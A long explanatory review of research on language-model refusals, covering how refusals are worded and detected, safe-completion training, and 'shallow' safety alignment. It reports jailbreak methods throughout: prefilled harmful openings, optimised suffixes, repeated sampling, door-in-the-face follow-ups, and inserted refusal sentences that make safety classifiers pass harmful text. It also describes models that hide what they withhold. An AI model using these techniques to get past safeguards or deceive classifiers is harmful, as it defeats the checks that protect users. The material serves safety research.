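The first token alone can be a strong sign of refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) examined responses to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. For Llama-3.1-8B, the token "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the answers, which mostly began with "The" or "To". In human talk, "Well" is a weaker signal. It opened fewer than a third of the refusals in the calls Kendrick and Torreira studied. But "I" is informative partly because of the subject matter, since many harmless responses to requests for a personal letter would also start with "I".

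People who reply quickly must have begun planning while the other person was still talking, and a model's refusal is also predictable before its first word. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the last token of the request. Given a request the model would refuse and one it would answer, the classifier scored the refused one higher more than 99% of the time. The refusals were still not inevitable, since raising the temperature to 2, which makes the sampler choose unlikely tokens more often, turned about 8% of them on average into something else.

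### Four kinds of response

Schegloff's distinction between what a reply does (its action) and how the speaker builds it (its format) is also useful for studying models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* applies a version of it, classifying responses by what they provide rather than what they say they will provide, because the two often differ. Combining action with format gives four kinds of response, though none of the model studies uses exactly these four.

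| Kind of response | Does the user get the requested content? | Typical opening | Result of searching the opening for refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | No | "I can't help with that" | Counts it as a refusal |
| Softened refusal | No | Sympathy, an apology or a reason | Misses it unless a stock phrase comes early |
| Compliance with a disclaimer | Yes | A warning or a statement of limits | May count it as a refusal |
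| Refusal followed by compliance | Yes, or partly | A refusal phrase | Counts it as a refusal |

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) searches for openings such as "sorry", "i cannot" and "no," to identify refusals. But a correct answer to a yes/no question may also begin with "no,", and "I'm not able to give legal advice" may come before three paragraphs of legal information.

The format can also change a great deal while the action hardly changes. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Qwen2.5 was given harmful requests that it would normally refuse. As the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the share of responses with a stock refusal opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%. The share of coherent responses that weren't refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%, because most of the lost openings were replaced by other ways of refusing. A search for stock phrases would therefore greatly overstate how much less safe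 the model had become.

### When a refusal sentence hides harmful content

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) shows that safety classifiers often fail to recognise a refusal followed by compliance, even though they read the complete response. The researchers inserted a refusal sentence into responses already labelled harmful and left the rest unchanged. One classifier, WildGuard-7B, had flagged 67% of 282 harmful responses. When "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request" came first, it reclassified 38% of the 282 as harmless, more than half of those it had caught. Control sentences, one of them about the capital of France, had this effect on fewer than 1%.

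"I cannot" alone changed the label on 4.6% of the harmful responses, and "I cannot fulfill your request" changed it on 21.4%. The refusal's position mattered less than its wording, as sentences in the middle or at the end also changed labels. In the worst combination of test set and position, at least one of three refusal sentences changed WildGuard's label on 59.4% of the harmful responses. Smaller classifiers were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

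The training data is a likely cause. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful". A classifier can do well on such data by treating refusal wording as proof of safety. Two classifiers trained on a different dataset, with more varied safe responses such as redirections and explanations, changed their labels only about 5% of the time, close to the rate for the control sentences. This fits the explanation, but the classifiers also differ in other ways.

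Some classifiers label harm and refusal separately, and the two labels don't always change together. When a refusal sentence changed WildGuard's harm label, its refusal label also changed in 62% of cases. For Qwen3Guard-8B the figure was only 19%, so it usually stopped labelling the response as harmful but still labelled it as compliance.

This matters for counting late refusals because a response that gives harmful content and then stops contains this mixture, and a classifier may label it safe because of the last sentence. WildGuard and a Qwen3Guard model were two of the three judges that identified the refusals in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. For the refusals with unusual openings, two other models also marked where each response declined and whether requested content came first, and one of the researchers settled disagreements. Other studies may lack that check. Feng and colleagues inserted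 their sentences, so the error rate on refusals that models write themselves could be higher or lower.

### How far the comparison with people holds

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* compares model and human refusals. It classifies the wording of refusals from 16 models, each given 200 harmful requests. Of these refusals, 90% were explicit, none contained a hedge, and only 3% delayed the refusal by explaining first. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0–4%.

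The human side of that comparison comes from earlier research on politeness, and nobody gave the same 200 requests to people. Someone who hedges when a friend offers coffee might be much blunter when a stranger asks for help with a violent crime. The 90% figure also isn't comparable to the 18 flat refusals among Kendrick and Torreira's 72, because an explicit refusal can still include an apology or an alternative. The difference in style is probably real, but these figures don't measure its size.

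Models also give different reasons from people. Bea's reason for refusing coffee implied no criticism of Rose. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, models cited an inability in only 1% of refusals, while in 70% they called the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong.

Giving the refusal before the reason does little to distinguish chat models from people. *Refuse without Refusal* sampled 256 examples from an existing safety-training dataset and found that most of the refusals came first, with an explanation after. Bea also explained herself after refusing, but her refusal followed a breath, a "well" and an expression of appreciation, which model refusals usually lack.

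The biggest difference between human and model refusals is what comes before them. A person may first pause, say a few small words and offer some courtesy, none of which gives the other person what they asked for. The text a model writes before refusing may be just as harmless, as in 29 of the 31 late refusals above, or it may contain most of a dangerous answer. A closer human parallel is someone who starts telling a secret and stops halfway. So a refusal at token 50 isn't necessarily a sign of politeness, and the human evidence doesn't support training models to refuse later.

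Delay also lets the person asking withdraw or change a request before it is refused. Rose could have done this as soon as she heard Bea hesitate, but a chat user normally sends a new request only after the refusal is complete. Jordan tested such follow-up requests using a technique psychologists call door-in-the-face, in which someone makes a large request, lets the other person refuse, and then asks for something smaller. In the original field experiment with people, this raised agreement to the smaller request from 16.7% to 50.0%.

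The results for models varied sharply. Jordan's smaller requests asked for a negative opinion about a single institution from a class. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered 29.3% of them when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the larger version. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. A refusal that remains in the conversation can therefore make a model either more or less likely to answer the next request.

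The kind of help requested made a more consistent difference. Jordan took 265 refused requests for usable content, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. The refusal disappeared in 263 cases.

### Safe completions

A model that will explain a topic but not give instructions could offer the explanation without waiting for a second request. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the problem with o3, an earlier model trained to either comply or refuse. It gave a full technical answer to a neutrally worded question about igniting a firework material, but refused when a request for the same information sounded slightly more suspicious.

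Safe-completion training starts with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each response with

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness can come from doing the task or from offering something useful in its place. For example, a bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with good alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. A complete but dangerous answer would score 1 × 0 = 0. So would dangerous instructions followed by an apology, provided that the model that scores safety doesn't make WildGuard's mistake.

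Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models, one trained with safe completions and one with refusals. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses and 87% of the refusal-trained model's as safe. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. GPT-5's gains over o3 were similar or larger, but those two models differ in many other ways.

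On OpenAI's automatic four-point scale, helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point. Part of that gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score. The matched safe-completion model did slightly worse on safety for malicious requests about illegal activity, although its failures tended to be less severe. In a separate test of biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

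A safe completion can still refuse in its first few words. In OpenAI's own example, GPT-5 begins by apologising and declining to give the technical details, then explains why and suggests safer sources of help. A general answer that leaves out the dangerous part without saying so has no refusal words, so none of the measures of depth applies to it.

### How users react

Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested reactions to several of these styles in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025). They showed each of 480 people in the United States eight prewritten responses and told them whether to imagine a harmless or a malicious reason for asking. Flat refusals got the worst ratings. Among the alternatives to full compliance, people liked partial compliance best. These responses gave a vague, general answer without stating a refusal. They lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction, relative to full compliance,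 by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Refusals with an explanation or a redirection were rated in between.

The imagined motive had little effect on the ratings overall, but whether the response matched what the person expected had a large effect. People also preferred full compliance when they were playing a malicious user, so their preferences are a poor guide to what a model should do. Nine chat models seldom used partial compliance. Reward models score responses during training, and many of those that Zheng and colleagues tested ranked partial compliance lowest.

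Partial compliance may be popular partly because it hides the refusal. Bea's hedged refusal worked because Rose could tell it was a refusal. When a model gives a vague answer that seems cooperative, the user may not realize it has held something back, and so may see no reason to rephrase the request or look elsewhere. The ratings also came from single exchanges in which people played a role, so they don't measure how users would feel if they later learned that the model had withheld something.

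Tone may matter as much as directness in some conversations. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm were more sympathetic than other refusals, but about 40% still presented the request as wrong. The study didn't measure how users reacted, but clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude towards people in that position.

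## The evidence that safety training mainly changes the first tokens

An early refusal is consistent with two different effects of safety training. The model might have learned to stop whenever its answer turns harmful, however far into the response that happens. Or it might have learned only to open with a refusal, and will still help if its response opens some other way. Ordinary tests can't easily tell these apart, because in both cases the model nearly always refuses in its first words.

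Qi and colleagues argue that safety training has mostly changed how current models begin their responses, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. A deeply aligned model, in their terms, can recover from a harmful start. Their work won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. They acknowledge that other researchers had already noticed parts of the pattern. Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues had found that the predictions of aligned and base models converge as a response gets longer, though they weren't studying safety in particular. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues had used a similar effect to design an attack.

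Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn the idea into two conditions. Let $t$ be the depth, $P_{\text{data}}$ the distribution of responses in the safety-training data, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ small numbers. Alignment is shallow if there are depths $t_1 \le t_2$ such that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{data}} \parallel P_{\text{aligned}}\big) < \varepsilon_1 \quad \text{for } t < t_1$$

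$$\big\lVert P_{\text{aligned}} - P_{\text{base}} \big\rVert < \varepsilon_2 \quad \text{for } t > t_2$$

where each $P$ is a distribution over the next token. In words, the aligned model matches the training data near the start of the response and is almost identical to the base model beyond $t_2$. The definition sets no upper limit on $t_2$, however. Every response ends somewhere, so if $t_2$ can be as large as the longest response, the second condition rules nothing out. It only has force when $t_2$ is small, and how small is a matter of judgement.

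### Base models with a refusal phrase

Qi and colleagues first tested whether a different opening is enough to make a model safe. They gave their 330 harmful requests to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, placed a short refusal phrase at the start of each response, and let the model continue. The table shows the share of harmful responses with no phrase and with three of the five phrases they tried.

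| Opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned versions scored 0% and 2.1% with no phrase added, so the most effective phrase made base Gemma about as safe as aligned Gemma. "I apologize" alone worked less well, perhaps because people also apologise before they help.

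In ordinary text, someone who writes "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely goes on to do what they just declined, so a base model given that opening will usually continue the refusal. Safety training could therefore remove nearly all harmful answers just by making such openings likely. The experiment shows that this would work, but it doesn't show that real safety training works this way.

The scoring may also make the base models look somewhat safer than they were. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so a response that apologised and then gave partial help could easily have counted as safe. Refusal sentences may also mislead GPT-4, as they misled the classifiers that Feng and colleagues tested. But a fall from 68.6% to 2.1% is probably too large for either problem to explain alone.

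Base models refuse some harmful requests without any added phrase. *base llms refuse too*, a post from September 2024, tested three of them on 100 harmful requests. They refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. Refusals were counted using a list of stock phrases, so the count probably missed some. Refusals written by ChatGPT in newer pretraining data may explain part of this behavior, but LLaMA 1, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half of the requests, often with a statement that it didn't understand or wasn't able to help. Pythia 12B, another open model, refused only 13%.

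The post also found that removing one pattern of internal activity in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 nearly eliminated refusals in the base model, and that the same pattern controlled refusals in the chat model. Training seems to have strengthened a behaviour that these models already had, which fits the shortcut well. It also means that if pretraining has already taught a base model to refuse at some depth, comparing the aligned model with it will miss that part of the behaviour.

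### The divergence along a harmful answer

To test whether safety training mainly changes the first tokens in practice, Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base versions of Llama and Gemma at each token position in harmful answers. The answers came from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safety training no longer worked. For both Llama and Gemma, the average KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

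Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence started at about 1.8 and fell to about 0.5. Because it didn't fall to zero, this model meets the formal definition only loosely.

A low divergence can still hide a useful change. Suppose that at some depth the base model gives a probability of 0.0001 to a token that would begin a refusal, and the aligned model gives it 0.05. If we treat everything else as a single alternative, the divergence is

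$$0.05 \ln \frac{0.05}{0.0001} + 0.95 \ln \frac{0.95}{0.9999} \approx 0.26$$

which is about half of Bach's later value. Yet a model with a 5% chance of breaking off at each token would do so within 40 tokens about 87% of the time. The divergence curve can't tell us whether the remaining 0.5 consists of chances to refuse or of something unrelated to safety.

Much of it may well be unrelated. Bach and colleagues counted "base-favored" tokens, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. The most frequent were punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful terms. After harmful requests the count fell from 45 near the start to 35 after about 15 tokens, and after harmless ones it fell from 30 to 25. So the gap between the models narrows with depth even when there is nothing to refuse, as Lin and colleagues had also found. (Here they compared the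 Llama 3.1 base model with the chat version of Llama 3, so some of the difference may come from the change of release.)

Format alone can also produce a large divergence. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation before deciding whether to answer. Both this model and an unaligned counterpart diverged sharply from the base model at the first token, and the divergence persisted, because the base model starts answering immediately. When *ShallowDefend* compared the aligned model with the unaligned one, most of the divergence was in the assessment, and it peaked around the decision.

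A more direct measure considers only the harmful token that actually comes next. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, define the suppression of the token at position $t$ as

$$\delta(t) = \log P_{\text{unaligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) - \log P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

which is positive when training has made that token less likely. They started from versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without their built-in refusals, and applied standard preference tuning with DPO. Across 200 unsafe responses, suppression between positions 20 and 100 averaged 3.3. With natural logarithms, a suppression of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely. This is hard to square with the idea that training leaves later tokens untouched.

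But a model can become less likely to write a particular harmful answer without becoming less likely to write harmful answers overall. The 200 responses came from the same collection as the training data, and DPO directly lowers the probability of responses like them, so the model may just have shifted to different wording. Checking this requires having the model generate its own responses.

### How a rare answer can still be one token away

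Suppose that after a harmful request, a model gives a probability of 0.001 to the token that opens a harmful answer. Once that token is in place, the model completes a harmful answer with probability 0.95. The overall probability is

$$0.001 \times 0.95 = 0.00095$$

or less than one in a thousand. Say the base model gave the opening token 0.8 and then continued with the same 0.95, for a total of 0.76. Training has made a harmful answer 800 times less likely, and the entire change is at the first token. Qi and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the first token has probability 0 and the rest has probability 1.

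A more deeply aligned model might also give the opening token a probability of 0.001, but then complete the harmful answer with a probability of only 0.05. On 330 harmful requests, the shallow model would give an average of 0.3 harmful answers and the deep one 0.02, so a standard test would most likely find none from either. If the tester supplies the opening token, though, the shallow model gives a harmful answer 95% of the time and the deep one 5%.

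The 0.95 must be the combined probability of all harmful continuations, since no single continuation is nearly that probable. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability two Llama base models gave each next token of existing refusals and harmful answers. It rose sharply after the first few tokens and then settled at around 0.5. At 0.5 per token, a particular 20-token continuation has a probability of about one in a million. But a harmful answer can be worded in a great many ways, and the probabilities of those wordings add up.

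### Harmful starts of increasing length

In their third experiment, Qi and colleagues gave aligned models the first few tokens of the harmful answers they had collected and let the models write the rest. As they supplied more tokens, the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the share was 42.1% after 5 tokens, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. The first five tokens, perhaps three or four words, produced nearly three-quarters of the total rise.

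This is better evidence than a divergence curve because the experimenters changed the opening and then observed what the model wrote. It shows that much of the model's safety depends on how the response begins, though training may also have affected later tokens. Even after 40 harmful tokens, 43% of the responses did not get the judge's top score. Some of these were probably recoveries, while others may have been confused or only partly harmful.

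The same test covers the models in Kumar and colleagues' paper before and after preference tuning, so the results give a sense of how much protection ordinary training provides later in a response.

| Model | Harmful starts that succeeded before tuning | After standard DPO | After DPO in stages of increasing difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
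| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

Standard tuning prevented between a third and three-fifths of the harmful continuations, so it clearly affected the response past the opening, though not reliably. (A GPT-4o-mini judge scored the responses, and it agreed with human labels in 93% of 200 cases.) The staged version presents easier training pairs first and updates the reference model between stages. It raised the average suppression at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0, and fewer harmful starts led to harmful continuations. Suppression rose at almost every position, including the first few, so these results can't show whether the improvement came from deeper suppression or from stronger training overall.

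Qi and colleagues found somewhat more direct evidence by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples of recovery. This raised the model's divergence at later tokens and made harmful starts far less effective. In Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, coauthor Prateek Mittal says deeper alignment is necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient.

Someone who can only send a message, and can't write the model's opening, may still be able to influence it. One attack adds an optimised string to the request to make an agreeable opening more likely. It succeeded on 36.5% of Qi's requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Another samples many responses under varied settings until one avoids the usual refusal, and succeeded on 54.9%. If a harmful opening has a probability of 0.001 on each try, the chance of getting at least one in 1,000 tries is already

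$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

and settings that make unlikely tokens more common would raise it further. Qi and colleagues see shallow alignment as a shared cause of these weaknesses, and of the ease with which later fine-tuning can undo safety training. That is plausible, but the success rates alone don't establish it. An optimised string might also work by making the request look harmless to the model, in which case the opening would change as a result of the failure and not as its cause.

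### Larger and newer models

Qi and colleagues worked with 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024. They chose Llama 2 and Gemma because, among open models, they considered these two the closest to leading commercial models in safety training. They could not check this because the commercial training was not public.

Several newer small models did worse than Llama 2. Bach and colleagues used long harmful starts and found attack success rates of 23.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 85.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, 90.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 96.1% for Qwen3-8B. Length made a large difference, since a four-token start succeeded only 47.5% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B. These rates aren't comparable with Qi's because the two studies used different requests and starts.

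Bach and colleagues also looked at what Qwen3-8B wrote after the harmful start. Of its 384 responses, 145 explicitly discussed whether the request was safe, but 136 of those were harmful anyway. The discussion typically came after the harmful content, so a model may raise the right concern too late to act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise finds that a model's internal activity can indicate harm deep into a response, even as the model keeps writing it.

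Making models larger doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. When Kumar and colleagues applied standard DPO to Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones came out less safe, although they did only one training run at each size and none of the models is large by current standards. The broadest recent evidence comes from *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026), which compared many open and commercial models. It found that many are still seriously vulnerable to manipulated response openings, but that reasoning before answering consistently offers some protection.

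Training can also spread its effect more evenly across a response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports that on safety prompts they diverge strongly from the base model throughout both the reasoning and the final answer. They diverge very little on general prompts, which suggests that the change is not just a new style that the model applies everywhere. The early concentration that Qi and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on how developers train a model, and isn't an unavoidable result of writing one token at a time.

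## Why safety training concentrates at the start of a response

Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why the effects of safety training concentrate at the start of a response. People who write training examples don't write answers that turn into refusals halfway, and a model that always refuses immediately gets no training in recovering from a bad opening. Lyu and colleagues later proposed that once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict the rest, so training on the later words changes it very little. All three explanations could be true, and some experiments fit more than one.

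### The examples people write

Someone refusing a request has no reason to write half of a harmful answer first. *Llama 2* (2023) describes guidelines under which a safe response should first address any immediate safety concern, then explain the risks, and then add further information. Annotators who follow that order put any refusal in the opening, so none of their examples show what to do after harmful text.

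The usual preference pair has a similar bias, because the first few words already distinguish a refusal from a harmful answer. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that cutting responses in general preference data to between a half and a quarter of their length made little difference to models trained on them with DPO. The difference between better and worse responses must therefore show up fairly early. But a quarter of a long answer can be a hundred tokens, so this is a much weaker finding than a difference concentrated in the first few words.

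In a more direct test, Lyu and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on refusals of 256 harmful requests. In the first version's training data, each refusal came directly after the request, while in the second's it came after 50 tokens of a harmful answer. When responses were made to begin with 50 tokens of a harmful answer, attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time against the first version and 9.0% against the second. The refusals were the same, so the difference came from the text before them.

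Human writing habits can't be the whole explanation, though. Meta collected only a few thousand human-written demonstrations for Llama 2's safety training before switching entirely to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators compared responses the model had written.

### The openings a model never tries

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own responses. Qi and colleagues point out that a model that nearly always opens with a refusal will almost never write a harmful opening, so training can't penalise what would have followed one. The model may already refuse reliably when reinforcement learning begins, because supervised training usually comes first.

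Some methods add to this problem by comparing several responses to the same prompt. If the responses have scores $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the learning signal for response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

When all the responses to a prompt get the same score, the model learns nothing from them, and some methods discard the prompt. Suppose a harmful opening has a probability of 0.001 and the model writes 16 responses to each prompt. The chance of at least one harmful opening per prompt is $1 - 0.999^{16}$, or about 1.6%. The model would learn nothing about recovery from the other 98% of harmful prompts.

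If this explanation is right, training models on responses that begin unsafely should help. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, did this with models that write a reasoning trace before answering. For some of the harmful prompts, they started the trace with unsafe reasoning from another model, so the model being trained had to change course to get a high score. They then tested the trained model on 313 harmful prompts, starting each trace with flawed reasoning from a different model.

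| Model | Safe answers before training, normal test | Before training, flawed start | After ordinary reinforcement learning, flawed start | After training with flawed starts, flawed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 57.8% | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 68.7% | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 95.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% | 99.7% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the Llama model's score on the normal test to 96.8%, but about a fifth of its answers were still unsafe after a flawed start. The training helped the first two models much more than the third, Qwen3. This fits the exploration explanation, because the first two often gave unsafe answers before training and so had much more of their own bad reasoning to learn from than Qwen3, which was already safe on most prompts. However, all three finished close to 80%, so Qwen3 may have gained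 less because ordinary training has a ceiling there. The comparison also assumes that both Qwen3 tests used the same version of the model.

Training the Llama model on traces that started with safe reasoning made it less safe than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Peng and colleagues explain that the model could score well by following the supplied reasoning, without learning to correct anything. Using flawed starts on every harmful prompt gave the model no practice at opening safely by itself, so it also worked less well than using them on only some prompts.

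These results support the exploration explanation for reasoning traces. They are weaker evidence about ordinary answers, where the user can already see any harmful text by the time the model changes course.

### Why the rest of a refusal teaches little

Training adjusts a model's weights by following the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. A token with a small gradient changes the model very little.

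The model first gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, $z$. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Supervised training minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. The gradient of this loss with respect to that token's logit is $p - 1$, so its size is 0.9 when $p$ is 0.1 and only 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. Suppose a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.1 after a harmful request, and gives each later word of the refusal 0.99. Training on this refusal then mostly makes the model more likely to start with "I".

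Lyu and colleagues call the underlying tendency autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of texts if, for any small number $\epsilon$, there is a depth $t_c$ beyond which the model is almost certain of each next token:

$$P_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

They assume this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in safety-training data. Like their definition of shallow alignment, this condition means little unless $t_c$ is small.

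This assumption implies a limit on how easily training can change later predictions. The limit applies to the matrix of how much each next-token probability changes when each logit changes. Beyond $t_c$, the squares of its entries add up to less than $2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the total is below 0.02, so changing the logits slightly barely affects the probabilities.

Their theorem extends this to repeated training steps. If the steps are small enough, supervised fine-tuning or DPO keeps the probabilities beyond $t_c$ within a chosen tolerance of the base model's. The result also covers the rejected answers in DPO. When the model is almost certain of the next harmful word, it is hard to make that word less likely through training.

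Lyu and colleagues measured probabilities of about 0.5 for later tokens, far below this near-certainty. These probabilities imply an average gradient size of about 0.5, more than half of the 0.9 in the example above. The softmax bound doesn't help at this level either, because with $\epsilon = 0.5$ it only limits the total to 1, and the total is below 1 for any prediction.

Lyu and colleagues describe their measurements as a softer version of the assumption and note that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many words could come next. A model halfway through a refusal may be almost certain to keep refusing but unsure whether the next word is "request" or "question". Most of the remaining gradient would then affect the model's wording and hardly change its choice between refusing and helping. This seems plausible and fits Bach and colleagues' finding that many of the later differences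 between base and aligned models involve punctuation and common words. But the theorem doesn't prove it, because the theorem is about individual tokens.

Small gradients can also add up over a long response. Suppose that in a 325-token refusal, the first five tokens each have a gradient of size 0.9 and the other 320 each have 0.01. The totals are 4.5 for the opening and 3.2 for the rest, which is not very concentrated. (Gradients from different tokens can partly cancel, so these sums are upper limits.)

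With a tolerance of 0.01, the theorem also allows very little total change to the weights. If the first token's logits were only as sensitive to the weights as later tokens' logits, none of the first token's probabilities could move by more than about 0.07. Safety training often has to move them much further. Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds at the start of the response, so the theorem shows how later tokens could stay the same, but not that training within this limit would produce a refusal.

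### Evidence from ordinary instruction training

Studies of general instruction training give the learning-signal explanation better support. Lin and colleagues, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), checked how a base model ranked the token that an aligned model chose at each position, and counted the position as shifted if that token was outside the base model's top three. *Nudging* (2024) used a similar method and found that these changes occur mostly where the base model is uncertain. The base model gave its top choice a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the positions that alignment had substantially changed. Alignment was therefore over 30 times as likely to substantially change an uncertain position as a confident one.

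*What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also reports that the differences shrink as a response gets longer. This may be because uncertainty often falls as a response develops. Since these results aren't specific to refusals, a lack of late refusals in the training data can't fully explain the early concentration. But the link with uncertainty may exist simply because, where a base model is confident, grammar or the facts leave only one sensible token, so there is no reason for alignment to change it.

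Qi and colleagues measured gradients directly, although they were training an aligned model on harmful answers, the reverse of safety training. The gradients were largest over the first few tokens of those answers, to which the model had also assigned the lowest probabilities.

Bach and colleagues also propose that position itself weakens the gradient, because later tokens depend on longer chains of earlier text and influence fewer later predictions. But Llama 2 learned well from refusals placed after 50 tokens of harmful text, which should have been hard if position were the main obstacle. Lyu and colleagues' account explains this result more easily, since the gradient has size 0.999 if the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.001 at that point. Training on late refusals therefore adds missing data and produces large gradients at the same time, so its success doesn't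 show whether missing data or small gradients caused the original problem.

### When the opening settles the outcome

Lyu and colleagues' theorem covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a score for the complete response. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the gradient at position $t$ depends on how $h_t$ varies with the token chosen there. If the expected harm is the same whichever token is chosen, training to reduce harm does not favour any of them. Young calls the depth beyond which this is always true the harm horizon.

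For example, suppose a model opens with "Sure" 80% of the time and "Sorry" 20% of the time. It finishes with a harmful answer in 95% of the first group and 1% of the second, or 76.2% overall. If a harmful response scores 1 and a safe one 0, the share of the variation in harm that comes from the first token is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 \times (0.95 - 0.01)^2}{0.762 \times 0.238} \approx 0.78$$

The later tokens together account for the other 22%. Unlike the exploration problem, this would remain even if the model wrote harmful openings more often, because those openings would already have largely determined the outcome.

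Young concludes that standard training objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them. This is too strong for cases where the opening only partly determines the harm, as in the example. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved recovery by more than 30 percentage points in two of Peng and colleagues' models, and standard DPO also reduced harmful continuations in Kumar and colleagues' tests. The reasoning models may be an easier case, since after a flawed start they still have much of the trace left to correct it before answering.

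Young proposes a penalty, applied at each depth after harmful text, for giving too little probability to words that would begin a recovery. In the idealised solution, the penalty adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. If the probability of recovery is 0.001, adding 5 to the log-odds raises it to about 0.13, and adding about 6.9 raises it to 0.5. The proposal is purely mathematical, and a real model might not be able to learn the ideal solution. Young also notes that stopping midway may sometimes be worse than finishing an answer and adding context.

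### Training recovery from the worst point

If models tend to continue whatever they have started, a response can also go wrong after its opening. Lyu and colleagues predicted that harmful text in the middle of a response can lead to a harmful continuation, even after a long safe opening, and confirmed this in tests.

As a remedy, they adapted adversarial training, which trains a model on the cases it handles worst. For each harmful request, they cut off a refusal at 32 random points and followed each truncated refusal with 50 tokens from a harmful answer. They picked the point where the model was most likely to continue the harmful answer relative to restarting a refusal, and trained it to refuse from there. Half of each training batch consisted of harmless requests, to preserve the model's normal behaviour.

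The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat with 25 and 100 tokens of harmful text.

| Training | After a safe opening, 25 tokens | After a safe opening, 100 tokens | Harmful start, 25 tokens | Harmful start, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals directly after the request | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Refusals after a harmful start | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Refusals from the worst of 32 points | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

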